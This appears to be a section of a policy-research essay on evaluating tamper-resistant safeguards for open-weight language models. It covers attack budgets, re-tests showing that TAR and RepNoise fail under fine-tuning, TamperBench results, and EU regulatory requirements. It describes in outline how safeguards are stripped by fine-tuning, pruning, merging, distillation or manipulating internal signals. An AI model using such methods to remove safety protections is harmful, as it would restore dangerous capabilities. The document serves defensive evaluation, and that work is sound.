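The attacking team should be independent of the developer. It should have the weights and a full description of the safeguard, because real attackers will have the weights and can often read about the method. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, argue that claiming a defence is robust requires testing it against attacks designed for it.

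The tests should also include different kinds of attack. Besides fine-tuning, Tse and colleagues list pruning (deleting parts of the network), merging (combining the model with another) and distillation (training a second model on the first one's outputs). *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate prompts or the model's internal signals with far fewer resources.

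A safeguard meets its budget only if every attack within that budget fails, so testers may have to spend the budget several times, while a real attacker spends it once. Trying nine kinds of attack at the full budget of $1 million each could cost $9 million. Starting with cheap attacks can save most of that, because the test ends as soon as one attack succeeds. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with simple tests in AI evaluations generally, and using more demanding ones only where the simple ones are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk.

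Testers should repeat an attack that fails. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, 40 failures in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of about 7%. An attacker who could pay for 100 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed. Testers should make at least as many attempts as the budget would buy, or state how far short they fell.

### Reporting capability against spending

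Most tests measure a model only before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) argue in *TAMPERTEST* that such tests cannot distinguish a safeguard that holds for 400 steps from one that fails at step 50. Their framework measures safety and general ability every 100 steps, multiplies the two scores and calculates the area under the resulting curve. This rewards models that stay both safe and useful, but a single total can hide when a model became dangerous.

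To check a budget, testers can instead plot P(s), the highest dangerous capability reached by any attack costing s or less, excluding attacks that ruined the model. The lowest s at which P(s) reaches ε is an upper estimate of the circumvention cost, since a better attack might need less. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models under attack decline unevenly and sometimes recover temporarily. P(s) never falls, however, because an attacker can keep the best version.

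The tests also need enough questions to give precise scores. Dahlgren and Muhamed used 100 per test, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about ±10 points. A pass within that margin of ε would be weak evidence that the safeguard meets its budget.

Testers also have to check how the safeguard affects legitimate use. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) note in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that overwriting a model with noise would make it highly tamper-resistant but useless. The protected model should therefore perform about as well as the reference model on general knowledge, reasoning and harmless questions in the restricted field. Testers should then fine-tune both models for ordinary purposes, such as summarising hospital records or writing in a neglected language, and compare how well they learn.

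### How TAR's early results fell apart

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks have little effect. According to Qi and colleagues, the original paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tests against 28 attacks. The revised version claims resistance to hundreds of steps and tests against up to 26 attacks.

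Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and RepNoise, an earlier defence by Rosati and colleagues, using the developers' released models and code. The RepNoise code had always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds they tried, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

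TAR's protected model started at about 25% on WMDP-Bio, the score expected from guessing. Its developers had reported that, of three of the attacks, two failed completely and one partly succeeded, raising the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated these attacks with five random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, each attack raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the original model's score.

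The paper's main table gave the mean of all 28 attacks, which hid part of the problem. Twenty of the attacks were variations of one approach on one dataset. Two others used LoRA and largely broke the safeguard, as the developers reported. If two attacks recover everything and 26 recover nothing, the average recovery is only about 7%.

The question format also affected scores. An early TAR model scored near 25% when testers compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, but above 45% when they used its usual chat format and read its full replies. A later version fixed this weakness but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. In both defences, as with other unlearning methods, fine-tuning on data without the restricted material also restored much of the lost ability.

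### Where safeguards stand in 2026

In their 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues found that safeguards added after pre-training had withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps when someone other than the developer tested them. Defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Part of that gap comes from the difference in units, since 300 steps of 32 examples each is 9,600 examples. But units don't explain why TAR's claimed resistance fell from thousands of steps to hundreds.

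*TamperBench* has the most systematic results for refusals. It tested 21 models against nine attacks: six with harmful data, two with harmless data and one that alters the model's internal signals. An automatic grader scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and plausibility. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack while keeping at least 90% of its general-knowledge score. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

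Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama model with published defences. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR version's general-knowledge score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the original. The researchers also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

Another of their experiments shows how a weak attack can make a defence look more effective than it is. A tuned version of a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attack used at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data. But under full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every version of the two defences in this experiment left harmfulness scores at 0.82 or more.

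Newer defences may be more consistent, but the evidence comes from their developers. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares a new method, BECON, with RepNoise after the same attack, using three random seeds and scores where lower is safer.

| Seed | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| Second | 44.4 | 24.6 |
| Third | 36.9 | 24.6 |
| Average | 32.3 | 25.6 |

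The paper's main results used only the first seed, which made RepNoise look much safer. Under a second attack, the two methods' averages were almost equal. Safety scores also vary in models without special defences. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and finds that the seed, the dataset and the randomness of the replies all change the scores, often substantially.

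Data filtering withstood about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in its developers' tests, although *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* disputes that result. For safeguards added later, no independent test published by early December 2026 appears to show one lasting more than several hundred steps. Even the smallest budget in the worked examples would cover thousands of steps many times over.

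### When the budget exceeds what a tester can spend

For now, most tests will end when a cheap attack removes the safeguard. If a safeguard survived the cheap attacks, few testers could afford to test it up to its full budget. In the worked examples, three years of protection against an attacker with $1 million required a safeguard that costs at least $2.7 million to remove today. Testers would have to infer from less expensive attacks whether a safeguard meets that budget.

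Testers could extend the curve of capability recovered against money spent beyond their own budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers recover 10% of a capability for $1,000 and 20% for $10,000, and that the safeguard counts as failed at 50%. If each further tenfold increase in spending adds another 10 points, the safeguard fails at $10 million. If the second measurement had been 25%, the same method would predict failure at about $460,000. A five-point error therefore changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and a safeguard that collapses suddenly would not follow the line. Testers could at least check the method by using the first part of a measured curve to predict the last part.

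Testing a smaller model is cheaper, but the result may not apply to the larger one. In *TamperBench*, harmful LoRA fine-tuning brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93 and the 8-billion version to 0.83. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous capability between safeguarded models and models stripped of their safeguards grows with model size. A small model may also be too weak to reach ε under any attack, in which case testing it provides no information about the larger model's safeguard.

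A safety margin gives a safeguard credit for only a fraction of the attack spending it survived in testing. With a margin of ten, a safeguard that survived $100,000 of attacks would get credit for $10,000. TAR's revised claim suggests that a margin of ten would not be excessive for developers' own results. But there is little evidence for choosing a particular margin, and no fixed margin covers an attack method nobody has thought of. Margins also make testing more expensive. With a margin of ten, a safeguard would have to survive $27 million of attacks to get credit for $2.7 million.

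Until someone shows that extrapolation works, a safeguard should get credit only for the spending that testers actually reached, less a margin.

### What regulators and companies ask for

The EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks since August 2025. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and the European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to those providers. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the EU's AI Office, write that the Code requires evaluations to be rigorous, target specific risk scenarios and match the context in which the model is expected to be used. For an open-weight model, that context includes people tampering with it, so testing only the released version would hardly be enough.

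The chapter's first recital in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for developers to keep assessing and mitigating risks after release, which an open-weight developer can only partly do. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that signatories judge risks against defined tiers with built-in safety margins. Neither provision specifies how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand.

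The Code also requires independent external evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer is exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption relies partly on comparable benchmark scores, which could mislead for open-weight models because removing the safeguards may take far more effort on one model than on another with the same scores.

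Anthropic requires its capability tests to match the effort it expects from adversaries, and OpenAI assumed a well-funded attacker when testing gpt-oss. Most open-weight developers publish nothing comparable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that the leading developers of open-weight models had rigorously tested what their models could do without safeguards. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one followed all four evaluation practices they checked, and most followed none.

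### What should follow from failure

If a safeguard fails its test, the developer should judge the model as though it had no safeguard. This makes no difference for a green-zone model in Tse and colleagues' scheme, because versions with the safeguard removed already count as an acceptable risk.

In the yellow zone, the developer can restrict access, for example by limiting downloads to approved users or offering the model through its own servers while it decides whether to release the weights. In the red zone, it delays the release until a new evaluation. If a model is found to be in the red zone after its weights are public, the response depends on hosting platforms and other organisations.

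A developer that restricts access first can still withhold the weights if testers find something alarming. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 this way. According to Tse and colleagues, the company's security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, and Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

A developer can also repair the safeguard and try again. The second test needs new attacks, because a safeguard trained against the attacks that succeeded may stop only those. Tamirisa and colleagues, for example, added some of their test attacks after finding that these attacks broke earlier versions of TAR. Tse and colleagues also recommend retesting whenever the training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release change materially.

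### Whether an unattainable budget is a ban

No current safeguard could meet the budgets in the worked examples, and even a perfect one would not last three years against the richest attacker. A rule with such budgets would therefore ban full open release in the affected tiers, and a rule-maker who wants a ban should arguably have to defend it as one. The ban would sacrifice benefits that Tse and colleagues list, including independent checks on developers' claims, research that needs access to the weights, private use on local machines and adaptation to neglected languages. Small developers would also be least able to afford the tests. Under the EU principle that Mougan and colleagues describe, a measure must be suitable, necessary and not clearly more burdensome than beneficial. A test that nobody can pass could be challenged as too burdensome.

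The highest tier ought to have this effect. If a model could help a small group kill millions of people, and that group could remove the safeguard, publishing the weights would give the group the dangerous version. Withholding the weights after a failed test is therefore the right decision. The budget differs from a permanent ban because a better safeguard could pass, and developers can still offer restricted access. The tiered release that Özcan and colleagues propose follows the same logic.

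This reply is convincing for mass-casualty harms but less so for the middle tier, where the amount of fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand depends heavily on forecasts of falling costs. A pessimistic forecast could lead a rule-maker to block a model whose benefits outweigh its risks. The rule-maker should say openly that no known safeguard passes and justify the restriction by comparing the harm with the benefits.

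Being open about this would also protect the tests. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering evaluations, developers could be led to game the tests with superficial safeguards. An unattainable budget makes this more tempting, because a lenient test becomes the only way to release the weights. A direct statement that developers may not yet release the weights of models in a given tier would be harder to evade.
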